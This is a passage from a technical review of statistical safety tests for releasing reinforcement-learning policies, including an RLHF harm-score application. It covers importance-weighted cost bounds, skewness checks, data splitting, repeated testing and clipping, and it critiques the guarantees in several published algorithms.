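**Average weight.** The expected weight is 1 when the logging policy has full support, so an average far from 1 is a warning. But the average of 1,000 ten-step weights has a standard error of 0.14, so 0.89 is well within the normal range. An average close to 1 also doesn't show which trajectories are costly. In the zero-failure example, the violations account for 0.05 of the expected weight. If the other weights have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.063, and the average would not reveal that the sample had missed every violation. The weights are more useful for testing the bound itself. Their true mean is 1, so if the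 t upper bound computed from the weights alone is below 1, it is too low on that dataset.

The **effective sample size** is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. A value of 46 from 1,000 trajectories is a good reason to distrust the bound. A high value is much weaker evidence that the bound is reliable, because the calculation ignores the costs. Doroudi and colleagues give an example in which two new policies have exactly the same distribution of weights, so the effective sample size would not distinguish between them. One policy moves back to the start of a ten-state chain almost every time, for a small immediate reward, while the other heads for a large reward at the far end. With 1,000 trajectories, importance sampling gave the worse policy the higher estimate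 about 60% of the time, because the logged data rarely included the large reward.

**Share of the largest term.** The central limit theorem applies only if the largest squared value becomes a negligible share of the sum of squares as n grows, so this share is a direct check on whether n is large enough. The operator should compute it from the weighted costs, because a huge weight on a harmless trajectory adds nothing to the average. Recomputing the bound without the largest term also helps. In the zero-failure example with one violation, removing that record lowers the bound from 0.132 to zero, so another dataset of the same size could easily have passed the policy. This check can't detect the problem in a dataset with no violations, because there is no violation to remove.

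**Sample skewness.** Putting the sample skewness into the Edgeworth formula gives an estimated miss rate. Hesterberg notes that the usual skewness estimate is biased toward zero. With the ten-step weights, for example, the sample skewness is typically about 7 instead of 15.5 in the 37.6% of datasets without a run of ten A's. The rule n ≥ 121γ² would then give about 6,000 trajectories instead of 29,000. The skewness of n numbers also cannot exceed about √n, the value it reaches when one number differs from all the rest, so at δ = 0.05 the estimated miss rate never exceeds about 16%, however high the true rate is. If the sample skewness is near √n, a single record determines the result, and the operator should not read the 16% as an estimate of the true rate. When all the weighted costs are equal, the skewness is undefined.

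**Counting the costly trajectories** is the easiest check and the only one in the list that reliably catches the zero-failure case. About 120 costly trajectories with similar weights keep the miss rate near 6%, and the operator needs more if the weights vary widely. A bound of zero from no costly trajectories is not evidence of safety. If none of n trajectories is costly, we can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of a costly one under the logging policy is below about 3/n. If a weighted cost can be as high as 50, 1,000 cost-free trajectories are compatible with an expected cost of up to 0.15. A large count can still mislead if the data contain many mild failures with small weights but are missing a few serious ones with very large weights.

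Hesterberg recommends checking for skewness by plotting the t statistic from many samples drawn with replacement from the data, and calculating the effect on the miss rate instead of judging it by eye. Analysts often plot the averages of these samples instead and judge whether they look normal. When Hesterberg shows audiences a slightly skewed plot of this kind, typically more than half say the skewness doesn't matter. They are used to looking at raw data, where the central limit theorem can still reduce the effect of skewness. A plot of averages already reflects that reduction, so any remaining skewness contributes directly to the error.

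**Simulated miss rates.** The most direct check is to generate many datasets from a source whose true expected cost is known, compute the bound for each, and count the misses. Hesterberg quotes a 1986 formula for the number of datasets needed. Estimating a 5% miss rate to within a tenth of its value, with 90% probability, requires 5,140 datasets, and a 1% miss rate requires 26,786. The researchers who gave the formula thought this many datasets prohibitive, but a modern computer can generate them quickly.

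The hard part is finding a source of datasets for which the true cost is known. One option is a simulator in which the operator can run both policies, using the logging policy to produce the datasets and the new one to find the true cost. The result is only as reliable as the simulator's model of rare failures. Another option is to treat the logged data as the whole population and draw new datasets from it. In the zero-failure example, if the data contain one violation, the original bound is valid, and the check gives the correct miss rate because about 36.8% of the new datasets lack the violation. If the data contain none, the original bound is too low, but the check gives a miss rate of 0% because the bound from every new dataset and the "true" cost are both zero.

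The operator should decide in advance what each check will do. A check that can only turn a pass into a refusal never increases the chance of releasing an unsafe policy, because the policy still has to pass the original test. Requiring at least 120 costly trajectories is one such check, although it will also refuse very safe policies whose failures are too rare to reach that number. But if the operator looks at the checks on the held-out data and then removes a large weight, switches to another bound or submits another candidate, an unsafe policy gets another chance to pass.

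## Using the bound as a safety test inside a learning system

In the standard design, a learning algorithm chooses one candidate on the training data, tests it once on the held-out data, and returns either the candidate or "No Solution Found". Some published systems depart from this design, which can raise the risk of returning an unsafe candidate well above δ.

### Why the choice and the test need separate data

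Searching for the policy with the lowest estimated cost favors policies whose estimates are too low. Importance weights make such policies easy to find, because a policy gets a low estimate if it avoids the actions in the trajectories that failed, even if those actions did not contribute to the failures.

Suppose a clinic treats patients from 50 groups, and a fair coin decides whether each patient gets drug A or drug B. The records cover 1,000 patients, with ten on each drug in every group. Both drugs cause a bad reaction in 6% of patients, so every policy has an expected cost of 0.06, above the threshold of 0.05. An algorithm picks, for each group, the drug with fewer recorded reactions. Patients who received that drug have a weight of 2, and the others have a weight of 0. On the same records, this policy typically has an average weighted cost of 0.023 and an upper bound of 0.034, and it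 passes the safety test in about 98% of datasets, but on 1,000 new records it would pass about 1% of the time.

Setting data aside for training widens the margin. If a fifth of the trajectories go to training, as in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the margin is about 12% wider than if the test used all of them. An even split makes it 41% wider, and giving four-fifths to training more than doubles it. But a large test set doesn't help if the training set is too small to produce a candidate worth testing.

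### What a pass means

The safety test limits the probability that an unsafe policy passes. The probability that a policy is safe, given that it passed, is a different quantity and can be much lower than 1 − δ.

Suppose a learning system submits 100 candidates over several years, each with fresh data, and 90 of them are unsafe because they are just above the threshold. At δ = 0.05, about 4.5 of the 90 pass on average. If each of the ten safe candidates has a 30% chance of passing, about 3 pass. So about 60% of the released policies are unsafe, even though each test meets its guarantee of passing an unsafe candidate at most 5% of the time.

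If u is the share of candidates that are unsafe and p is the pass rate of the safe ones, the unsafe share of released policies is

uδ / (uδ + (1 − u)p)

when each unsafe candidate passes with probability δ. With u = 0.5 instead of 0.9, the share falls from 60% to 14%. Lowering δ helps less than one might expect, because safe candidates then pass less often too. With normally distributed estimates, cutting δ to 0.01 would reduce the safe candidates' pass rate from 30% to about 11%, and 44% of the released policies would still be unsafe.

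Papers sometimes blur this distinction. Berducci and Grosu conclude from a pass that the policy's expected cost is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues call an individual policy "safe" if it passes, and say the word describes our belief about the policy given the data, not the policy itself. But a reasonable belief also depends on how many of the learner's candidates are unsafe, which the test doesn't measure.

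Chittepu and colleagues define "No Solution Found" as safe, so an algorithm that refuses every candidate always meets the guarantee. To judge a system, we also need to know how often it finds an improvement and how dangerous the policy that stays in place after a refusal is.

### Improving a policy that already works

Thomas and colleagues designed their 2015 algorithm for an operator worried about making a working policy worse. It computes a lower bound on reward, and in their experiments the threshold for that bound is an estimate of the initial policy's performance.

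The search for a candidate takes the coming test into account. Among the policies that it predicts will pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. If it finds none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted lower bound. With few training trajectories this search tends to overfit, meaning that it finds a policy that looks excellent on the training data and then fails the test. A second version of the search therefore blends each policy with the initial one:

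blended probability = α × π_new(a | s) + (1 − α) × π_initial(a | s)

It chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the training set and scoring the result on the rest. With α = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time has a blended probability between 20% and 70%. Blending also limits the importance weights. If the initial policy collected the data, ten such actions in a row have a weight of at most 269, compared with 9,537 without blending.

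The experiments tested the algorithm on three problems with δ = 0.05: a 4 × 4 grid in which the program moves from one corner to the opposite corner and loses a point for each step, the mountain car, and an advertising task that used data from a Fortune 20 company. On the mountain car, the version with a concentration inequality never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but could improve it with 900, or with 400 when the search used blending. The t version needed fewer trajectories, and a version that resampled the data needed the fewest. With 5,000 trajectories, all three found an optimal policy. On the grid, conservative policy iteration, an older method with an improvement guarantee, would have needed more than 1,400 trajectories to make a single change.

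They then ran the algorithm repeatedly on all three problems and counted how often it wrongly declared a policy safe. It made no such errors on the grid or the advertising task, and its error rate on the mountain car was below 0.6% for every version.

A few clean runs are weak evidence, just as a small dataset without failures is. At 95% confidence, N clean runs rule out only error rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/N). This limit is 3.0% for the 100 runs on the grid and 26% for the ten runs on the advertising task.

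The low error rate on the mountain car is also little evidence that the t bound is accurate. The resampling bound had an error rate of about 5% in the paper's test on gamma-distributed data, but its rate also stayed below 0.6% on the mountain car. This is probably because most candidates were clearly better than the initial policy, so passing them would have been correct under almost any test.

### Testing again on the same trajectories

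Daedalus is the repeated version of the algorithm. In each round it collects more trajectories with the best policy it has accepted so far, adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, and submits one new candidate. When it accepts a new policy, it empties the test set.

Thomas and colleagues guarantee a risk of at most δ per round. By the union bound, the risk over k rounds is at most kδ. The paper prints this limit as 2δ, which is correct only for two rounds.

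The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. Old test trajectories can influence later candidates indirectly, because they helped decide which policy collected the new training data, and the next candidate came from those data. The next test reuses the old trajectories, so the weighted costs or rewards may no longer be unbiased estimates for the new candidate.

Thomas and colleagues accept this reuse because they expect the bias to be small and the test set now grows with every round. With 200 trajectories on the mountain car, Daedalus2 reached an average score between 0.7 and 0.86 with the t and resampling bounds, compared with about 0.6 for a single run of the basic algorithm. They attribute the gain to collecting data with improving policies, which tightens the bounds on even better policies. The error rates below 0.6% come from Daedalus2, so the reuse did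 no visible harm there, but their proof doesn't cover it.

Repeated testing also favors policies that resemble the current one, because their importance weights vary less and their margins are narrower. To counter this, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, release several different policies in each round and collect equal amounts of data from each. They chose the t test because it performs well and requires little computation, and their guarantee again applies to each round separately. If r policies each pass a test at level δ in the same round, the chance that at least one is unsafe can be as high as rδ.

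Berducci and Grosu's algorithm retests within a single update. It splits the data once and then repeats the following steps up to L times:

1. Adjust the policy on the training set.
2. Compute the upper bounds on the held-out set.
3. If every bound is at or below its threshold, release the policy and stop.

The proof covers a single test of one policy. The algorithm runs up to L tests on the same held-out trajectories and releases the first policy that passes, so the chance of releasing an unsafe policy can be as high as Lδ.

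With L = 10 and δ = 0.05, that limit is 50%. The actual risk depends on how much the successive policies differ. If all ten are just above the threshold and nearly identical, their bounds are too low on the same datasets and the risk stays near 5%. If their estimates were independent, the risk would be about 40%. Small updates should keep it closer to 5%. A high learning rate makes successive policies less alike, and the operator most needs the test when the learning rate is high.

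The algorithm can easily fix this by training for all L steps and testing only the last policy, or by using the training data to predict which policy will pass and testing only that one. If it has to test all ten, it can divide the level of each test by ten. With three costs and 500 trajectories, this makes the margin about 38% wider than for a single candidate.

Training data can also leak into the safety test in a second way. As printed, the algorithm adds each round's trajectories to one growing buffer and splits the buffer again before the next update, so trajectories that helped train the current policy can land in the held-out set. Assigning each trajectory permanently to the training set or the held-out set when it arrives would prevent this.

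### When the threshold is an estimate

The cart-pole experiments start from a random policy, which fails often. A strict fixed threshold would block every early update, including large improvements. Berducci and Grosu therefore use the current policy's estimated cost as the threshold. The error in that estimate, which they leave out of their proof, makes a more dangerous policy more likely to pass the test.

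Suppose the new policy is very slightly more dangerous than the current one, and the two cost estimates are independent and normally distributed. With an exact threshold, the new policy would pass 5% of the time. If the threshold's standard error is half that of the new policy's estimate, the new policy passes 7.1% of the time. If the two standard errors are equal, it passes 12.2% of the time.

A better method is to put the bound on the difference. If the current policy collected the data, each trajectory gives an unbiased estimate of the change in expected cost:

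D = wG − G = (w − 1)G

The operator computes the Student-t upper bound from the D values and releases the new policy if the bound is at or below zero. This test needs no separate threshold and accounts for the uncertainty in both costs.

It can also be much more precise, because the two costs come from the same trajectories and much of their variation cancels. Suppose 5% of ten-step episodes fail regardless of the actions taken, the current policy picks action A half the time, and the new policy picks it 55% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.23 for the weighted cost wG but only 0.07 for D. With 1,000 trajectories, the margin falls from 0.012 to 0.004. D can still have a long right tail, so the sample must also be large enough for the t approximation to hold.

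Comparing each candidate with the current policy also lets errors build up. If a more dangerous policy passes by mistake, its higher cost becomes the standard for the next candidate. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by using the initial policy's estimated performance as the threshold throughout.

### The cart-pole results

Berducci and Grosu compared their algorithm with ordinary policy-gradient learning, which updates the policy in the same way but never tests it. They used δ = 0.05 and five runs per setting. With a learning rate of 0.025, both methods raised the reward and lowered the cost, but ordinary learning did so faster. With a learning rate of 0.25, ordinary learning became unstable and its cost swung widely, while their algorithm's average cost fell steadily.

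The safety test therefore seems to protect against a badly chosen learning rate. This is useful because finding a good learning rate usually takes trial and error, which is expensive or dangerous on a real machine.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for the guarantee. Berducci and Grosu report average costs, not the number of updates that made the policy more dangerous. Even if none of the five runs had such an update, the true rate could be as high as 45% per run. It is also unclear how much the t bound contributed. A useful control would be to accept a policy whenever its estimated cost, with no margin added, is at or below the threshold. If that worked equally well, the bound would add little in this problem. The experiment also covers only one of their two algorithms, the one that doesn't learn a model of the environment.

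### Harm scores for language models

Chittepu and colleagues apply the safety test in a setting where the operator can run the new policy before releasing it. The policy is a language model, whose state is the user's prompt and whose action is the whole response. Because a harmful response in a laboratory hurts no one, the candidate model can answer the test prompts itself. The evaluation is therefore on-policy and needs no importance weights.

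HC-RLHF builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using people's comparisons of its responses. It learns two scoring models from these comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harm. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score, plus a margin, at or below a threshold τ. Finally, it scores this candidate model's responses to held-out prompts and returns the model only if the t upper bound on the average harm score is low enough. The paper uses a safety set of 4,000 data points and δ = 0.1.

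The theorem assumes that the harm scores are normally distributed. They almost certainly aren't, but this probably matters little here. With 4,000 scores and δ = 0.1, the Edgeworth formula gives a miss rate of at most 12% if the skewness is below about 10, and harm scores are unlikely to be that skewed without importance weights.

To check the guarantee, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the threshold on a large held-out dataset. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 30 trials puts the true failure rate at no more than 9.5%. This only just supports the claim that the rate is below 10%, since with 28 trials the limit would have been above 10%.

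None of the 30 candidates was unsafe, so the result doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe ones. It is mostly evidence about the training step, which keeps the average harm score well below the threshold. With 128 responses per training step, the formula adds a margin of about 0.5 standard deviations to that average during training, compared with about 0.02 in the final test on 4,000 responses. Measuring how often the test passes unsafe candidates would require submitting some that are known to be slightly unsafe.

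Another experiment trained a larger model, Llama3.2-3B, with five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the harm score without a statistical test, failed at −9 and −12. Each method was run only once per threshold.

The algorithm as printed is correct only when the threshold τ is zero, because it computes the bound from the raw harm scores and compares it with zero. With τ = −12, it would pass a model with an upper bound of −1, even though −1 is above the threshold. Subtracting τ from every score before computing the bound fixes this.

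It is also unclear what a harm score of zero means. The harm model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and its training depends only on the difference between their scores, C₁ and C₂:

Pr(response 1 is more harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(C₂ − C₁))

Adding 5 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged, but it could turn a pass into a refusal. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training objective that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so nothing in the objective ties the threshold to a particular level of harm. The t bound on the average score may be accurate, but the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

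One comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't use the harm model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the Llama models' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response as more harmless in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, and rated the rest as ties.

### Choosing from a fixed list without a split

An operator who lists the candidates before seeing the data doesn't need to split it. Testing each of the ℓ candidates on all the data at level δ/ℓ keeps the risk at or below δ.

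Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, start from such a list, although they still split the data to fit a model that their cost estimates use. They study agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, such as warehouse robots that someone else programmed. The paper gives formulas for both a Student-t bound and an empirical Bernstein bound (a concentration inequality). It mentions setting the Bernstein bound's constants by hand in all the experiments, which suggests that the results rely on that bound rather than the t bound.

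Dividing δ among a long list of candidates means each one needs a wider margin. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) considered 2,949 candidate policies for deciding which of a technology company's users should receive text messages. A policy was acceptable if it didn't reduce user retention and didn't raise messaging costs by more than 50%, and δ was set to 0.1. The margins below are in standard errors of the full dataset, assuming normal estimates and δ divided equally among the tests.

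| Method | Policies tested | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on 25% of the data, test on 75% | 1 | 1.9 |
| Choose on 50%, test on 50% | 1 | 2.3 |
| Choose on 75%, test on 25% | 1 | 3.3 |
| Test the whole list on all the data | 2,949 | 4.1 |
| SNPL | 10 | 2.6 |

SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) uses all the data both to choose a policy and to test it. It goes through the list of policies, adds random noise to each one's bound, and keeps the first ten whose noisy bounds clear a noisy threshold. It then computes stricter, noise-free bounds for these ten and returns the best policy that passes. If none passes, it keeps the existing policy.

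The noise makes the choice *stable*, which means that changing one record changes the probability of any particular selection by a factor of at most e^ε. A selection that depends so little on each record can't fit the accidents of the data closely, so a small correction to δ is enough. With ε = c/√n, the corrected level is

δ′ = (δ − b) × exp(−c²/2 − c√(ln(2/b)/2))

where b is any number between 0 and δ. Cho and colleagues use c = 0.1. With the best choice of b, this reduces the level only from 0.1 to about 0.081.

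SNPL handles one-step decisions and uses either empirical Bernstein bounds or large-sample normal bounds. With thousands of records, the t bound could replace the normal bounds with almost no change.

In 300 simulations with 12,000 records each, the Bernstein version of SNPL released a new policy 99% of the time, compared with 34% for the best of the alternatives, which included three data splits and testing the whole list. None of the policies that SNPL released broke either limit.

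The data splits did worse with small samples and normal bounds. With at most 500 records, up to 44% of the policies released after a 75% training split were unsafe. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the normal approximation, which is plausible because the split left at most 125 records for the test. But the 44% is a share of released policies, not of all simulations, so it could exceed δ even if the bound were exact. It would be consistent with δ = 0.1 if the procedure released a new policy in fewer than 23% of the simulations.

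It is less clear that SNPL's results come from its noisy selection. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one record. With 12,000 records and ten policies to select, the paper's formulas give the noise on each policy's bound a scale of at least 29, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. SNPL therefore in effect tests ten policies picked almost at random.

Picking policies at random works well if most of the list is good, which may have been true here. Most of the company's 1.2 million records had been used to build the list, so that it roughly traced the best trade-offs between retention and cost. On synthetic data, SNPL released a new policy in only about 20% of runs, whether the list had 500 policies or 2,500, while testing the whole list succeeded in 54% to 63% of runs. Cho and colleagues explain that they designed SNPL for weak signals and long lists, and that the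 synthetic data have a stronger signal.

The noise would be a bigger problem for long trajectories, because its scale is proportional to the largest possible importance weight. That weight is 2 for the text messages and 110 for ten steps of the two-action example.

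## Other upper bounds and what each one costs

Most bounds that don't rely on a normal approximation hold at every sample size, but they need a known maximum for the weighted costs. This maximum depends on the largest possible importance weight, which also sets the amount of noise in SNPL. If the maximum is large, the bounds can be too wide to use. Other bounds keep the normal approximation and correct it for skewness. They need less data, but their error rate can still exceed δ.

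### Adjusting the t bound for skewness

The Edgeworth expansion predicts how far the t bound's miss rate will exceed δ, so an analyst can widen the margin to compensate. Hesterberg gives a skewness-adjusted t interval based on a 1978 test by Johnson. As a one-sided upper bound it is

U = X̄ + (s/√n) × [t + κ(1 + 2t²)], where κ = γ̂/(6√n)

Here t is the usual quantile and γ̂ is the sample skewness. At δ = 0.05 the adjustment adds about 1.07γ̂/√n standard errors to the margin. With the adjustment, the error in the miss rate shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In Hesterberg's simulations with exponential data, the adjusted interval needed 220 observations to bring each one-sided miss rate within a tenth of its nominal value, compared with 4,815 for the ordinary t interval.

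The adjustment adds little when a sample is missing the largest weights, which is when the bound most needs raising, because such a sample also has a low γ̂. With 1,000 ten-step trajectories from the two-action example, each with a cost of 1, the adjustment raises the typical bound from 1.05 to 1.07 if the data contain no run of ten A's, and from 1.24 to 1.32 if they contain one. The adjustment never adds more than about 1.07 standard errors, because γ̂ cannot exceed about √n. It adds nothing when the data contain no failures.

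### Resampling the data

The *bootstrap* treats the data as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. The resampling bound that did well in the 2015 experiments is a version called BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated". As an upper bound it works as follows:

1. Draw n weighted costs from the data, with replacement, and record their average. Do this 2,000 times.
2. Find the share of these averages that lie below X̄, and convert it to a normal quantile z₀.
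3. Compute a = γ̂/(6√n), the "acceleration".
4. With z as the normal 1 − δ quantile, compute the adjusted level Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))).
5. Use the quantile of the 2,000 averages at that level as the upper bound.

With symmetric data, z₀ and a are close to zero and the bound is the 95th percentile of the averages. Right-skewed data raise the percentile. For the ten-step weights, the bound is roughly the 97th percentile when the sample has no run of ten A's and the 98th when it has one.

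Two studies seem to disagree about how well BCa works. In the 2015 test on gamma-distributed data, Thomas and colleagues found that its error rate stayed near the intended 5% at every sample size from 20 to 2,000. Owen found that in samples of 2 to 20, the rate at which BCa intervals contain the true mean is very often far below the intended level. With two observations, the 95% BCa interval runs only from the smaller value to the larger, while Student's interval is 12.7 times as wide.

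The two results hardly overlap, because their sample sizes coincide only at 20 and Thomas and colleagues tested a lower bound, while Owen counted misses at both ends. For right-skewed data, a lower bound is easier to get right than an upper bound. In Hesterberg's exponential simulations, which did not include BCa, every interval was too short on the right. The gamma test is therefore weak evidence for a BCa upper bound on cost. In large samples, BCa's one-sided error shrinks as 1/n, so it should eventually be more accurate than the t bound. But each resampled average uses only values in the data, so the BCa bound can never exceed the largest weighted cost observed, and it is zero if there were no failures.

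The *bootstrap t* resamples the t statistic instead of the average. For each resample, with average X̄* and standard deviation s*, the analyst computes

t* = (X̄* − X̄) / (s*/√n)

and finds q, the δ quantile of these values. The upper bound is X̄ − q × s/√n. In effect, the data supply their own t table. With right-skewed costs q usually lies below −1.645, which widens the margin. This was the most accurate interval in Hesterberg's exponential simulations and needed only 101 observations to meet the same standard. On his telephone repair times, both the bootstrap t and the skewness-adjusted interval extend about 9% further above the mean than the ordinary t interval.

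Critics usually complain that bootstrap t intervals are long and sometimes infinite. If all the values in a resample are equal, s* is zero and t* is infinite. Owen saw infinite intervals with 19 observations of count data. He keeps the interval finite by giving every observation a random positive weight instead of leaving some out of each resample.

In a safety test, though, an infinite bound can be the right answer. In the earlier example, 0.1% of logged trajectories are violations with a weighted cost of 50. If a dataset of 3,000 contains only one or two violations, more than 5% of resamples contain none, so q is minus infinity and the test rejects the policy. The bound is therefore too low only when the dataset contains no violations, which happens 5.0% of the time. The ordinary t bound is too low in 19.9% of datasets of this size. With 5,000 trajectories, the two miss rates are 0.7% and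 12.5%, respectively. With 1,000, both are 36.8%, because both methods fail when the dataset contains no violations.

### Bounds that use a known maximum

If every weighted cost lies between 0 and a known maximum b, the operator can use a bound whose miss rate is at most δ for any n and any amount of skewness. A known maximum rules out the larger and rarer outcomes on which the Bahadur–Savage argument depends. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives

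U = X̄ + b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

It ignores the observed spread, so its margin is the same whether the costs vary a lot or hardly at all. The *empirical Bernstein* bound of Maurer and Pontil uses the sample standard deviation:

U = X̄ + s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Thomas and colleagues state both as lower bounds, and reversing the signs of the margins gives these upper bounds. The last term of the Bernstein bound is the *range term*. It allows for large values that the sample may have missed, so the bound stays above zero even when the data contain no failures.

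In the ten-step example, b is 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. For the next table, we assume that δ is 0.05 and that 5% of episodes fail at a cost of 1, regardless of the actions taken.

| Bound | Margin, 1,000 direct runs | Margin, 1,000 logged trajectories | Logged trajectories for a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student t | 0.011 | 0.054 | 7,300 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.027 | 1.04 | 90,000 |
| Hoeffding | 0.039 | 4.26 | 45 million |

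All three bounds are usable with direct runs. With logged data, the Bernstein margin is 1.04, of which the range term contributes 0.95. No policy could pass, because the margin alone exceeds the maximum possible cost of 1. The range term falls as 1/n and the other term as 1/√n, so the range term is larger until about 112,000 trajectories. Longer episodes increase both the margin and the range term's share of it, because each extra step multiplies b by 1.6 but the typical spread by only about 1.17.

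The t bound's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. By the Edgeworth formula, its miss rate would be about 14% at 7,300 trajectories, and it would need about 550,000 to lower that rate to 6%. An operator who needs a real guarantee and can accept a margin of 0.02 would do better with the Bernstein bound and 90,000 trajectories.

All these figures improve when the new policy is closer to the logging policy. If the new policy takes A 55% of the time instead of 80%, b falls to 2.6 and the Bernstein margin with 1,000 trajectories is 0.042.

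On the mountain car, b was in the billions and the weighted scores averaged 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave −129,703. The useful bounds were 0.055 from Anderson's inequality, which compares the whole distribution of the sample with the true one, and 0.154 from the clipped bound that Thomas and colleagues proposed.

Neither method works as well for upper bounds. Anderson's inequality leaves a small share of the probability unaccounted for. In the worst case for a lower bound, that share is at zero, so b does not matter, but in the worst case for an upper bound, it is at b.

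### Clipping the weights

*Clipping* the values at a limit c replaces b with c in the range term. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. In the mountain car problem, the best c was around 100, while b was more than ten million times larger.

Clipping the weights makes an upper bound on cost too low. In the ten-step example with a cost of 1 in every trajectory, the true expected cost is 1. Clipping the weights at 27.5 lowers the average to 0.92, and clipping at 7 lowers it to 0.70. More data would not help with clipping at 7, because the bound would approach 0.70 and almost always fall below the true expected cost.

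The operator can repair this by adding an allowance for what clipping removed. With full support the weights average 1, so the average weight removed is 1 − E[min(w, c)]. If a trajectory's total cost G is at most 1, the cost removed cannot be larger than that. Therefore

expected cost ≤ E[min(w, c) × G] + 1 − E[min(w, c)]

The right-hand side simplifies to 1 − E[min(w, c) × (1 − G)]. This is the reversed estimate described earlier, but with clipped weights.

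### Reversing the estimate

Without clipping, the reversed estimate 1 − w(1 − G) has the right mean under full support, and its errors tend to be on the safe side, overestimating the cost. Clipping also raises the estimated cost, because it lowers w(1 − G).

A dataset with no violations also no longer gives a bound of zero. In the example with 1,000 trajectories and violations of weight 50, suppose the other weights have a standard deviation of 2. When the data contain no violations, the average weight is typically about 0.95, because the violations' weight is missing. The reversed estimate is then about 0.05 and the t upper bound about 0.15, so the policy would usually fail a threshold of 0.05.

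Replacing the cost G with 1 − G also lets us apply the clipped lower bound from 2015 to costs. Subtracting any lower bound on the mean of w(1 − G) from 1 gives an upper bound on the expected cost. This requires a known maximum for the total cost but not for the weights. If we define the mountain car's cost as 1 minus its score, the lower bound of 0.154 becomes an upper bound of 0.846 on the expected cost, which is estimated at 0.809. The empirical Bernstein bound on the weighted costs would have a range term of about 130,000.

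The price is usually a larger variance. Suppose a fraction p of episodes fail at a cost of 1, independently of the actions, and let M be the mean squared weight. Reversing the estimate then adds

(M − 1) × (1 − 2p)

to the variance. This is positive when fewer than half of the episodes fail, and it is largest when failures are rare. In the ten-step example with 5% failures, the variance rises from 1.08 to 19.7, and the t bound needs about 133,000 trajectories for a margin of 0.02 instead of 7,300. If the new policy takes A only 55% of the time, the variance rises from 0.053 to 0.147, which an operator might accept in exchange for safer errors. The operator has to choose between the two estimates before seeing the held-out data.

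### Betting against a high cost

The bounds so far assume that the operator fixes the number of trajectories in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator can check the bound after every trajectory and stop as soon as the policy passes.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a series of bets. Divide each weighted cost by b, so that the result Y lies between 0 and 1. To test whether the mean of Y could be m, start with a capital of 1 and bet that the observations will tend to fall below m. Each observation multiplies the capital by

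1 + λ × (m − Y)

The bettor chooses the stake λ, between 0 and 1/(1 − m), before seeing Y. If the true mean is m, the game is fair and the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the capital in a fair game has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. At δ = 0.05, a bettor who turns 1 into 20 has good evidence that the mean is below m. The upper bound is b times the largest m for which the capital has not reached 1/δ.

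The bound still depends on the range. If every cost is zero, even a bettor who always stakes the maximum gets a bound of about 3b/n. With b = 50 and 1,000 trajectories, this is 0.15, whereas the t bound would be zero. A cautious bettor stakes less than the maximum, because a single observation of Y = 1 at the maximum stake would wipe out the capital.

### Clipped weights and betting in Dejavu

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) build a safety test called Dejavu from clipped weights and a betting sequence. Dejavu trains candidate policies in a simulator and tests each one on real trajectories from the currently deployed policy. Because the test uses only real data, an inaccurate simulator cannot invalidate it, but such a simulator will tend to produce candidates that need more data to pass.

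Dejavu uses per-decision weights and clips the running product of the ratios at a limit c. With step costs between 0 and 1, discount factor β and H recorded steps, a trajectory's weighted cost is at most

b = c × (1 − β^H) / (1 − β)

The candidate passes if the betting bound, plus an allowance of β^H/(1 − β) for costs after step H, is at or below the cost limit.

Tangri and Calliess clip the product of the ratios because clipping each ratio separately is much worse. Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel when multiplied, but clipping each ratio reduces the large ones before they can cancel the small ones. If the limit on each ratio is 1, the estimated cost is on average no higher than the logging policy's cost, so the test cannot detect any danger that the new policy adds. Tangri and Calliess also considered subtracting a cost model's predictions to reduce the variance, but this would triple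 the width of the range.

Their proof assumes that no weight ever exceeds c, in which case clipping removes nothing. To make this plausible, a penalty during training keeps each candidate close to the current policy. They also derive a limit on the cost that clipping can hide. If r_t is the average clipped weight at step t, the hidden cost is at most

(1 − r₀) + β(1 − r₁) + β²(1 − r₂) + …

If the assumption holds, every r_t is 1 and this sum is zero. In the experiments, c was about 2.72 and the average clipped weight was below 1 on all three tasks. The last column of the next table gives the limit on the hidden cost if the loss was the same at every step.

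| Task | Cost limit | Average clipped weight | Most that clipping could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity: a simulated robot runs forward but must not run too fast | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| PointGoal: a robot reaches a target while avoiding hazards | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| IcyLake: a program crosses a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding icy tiles | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

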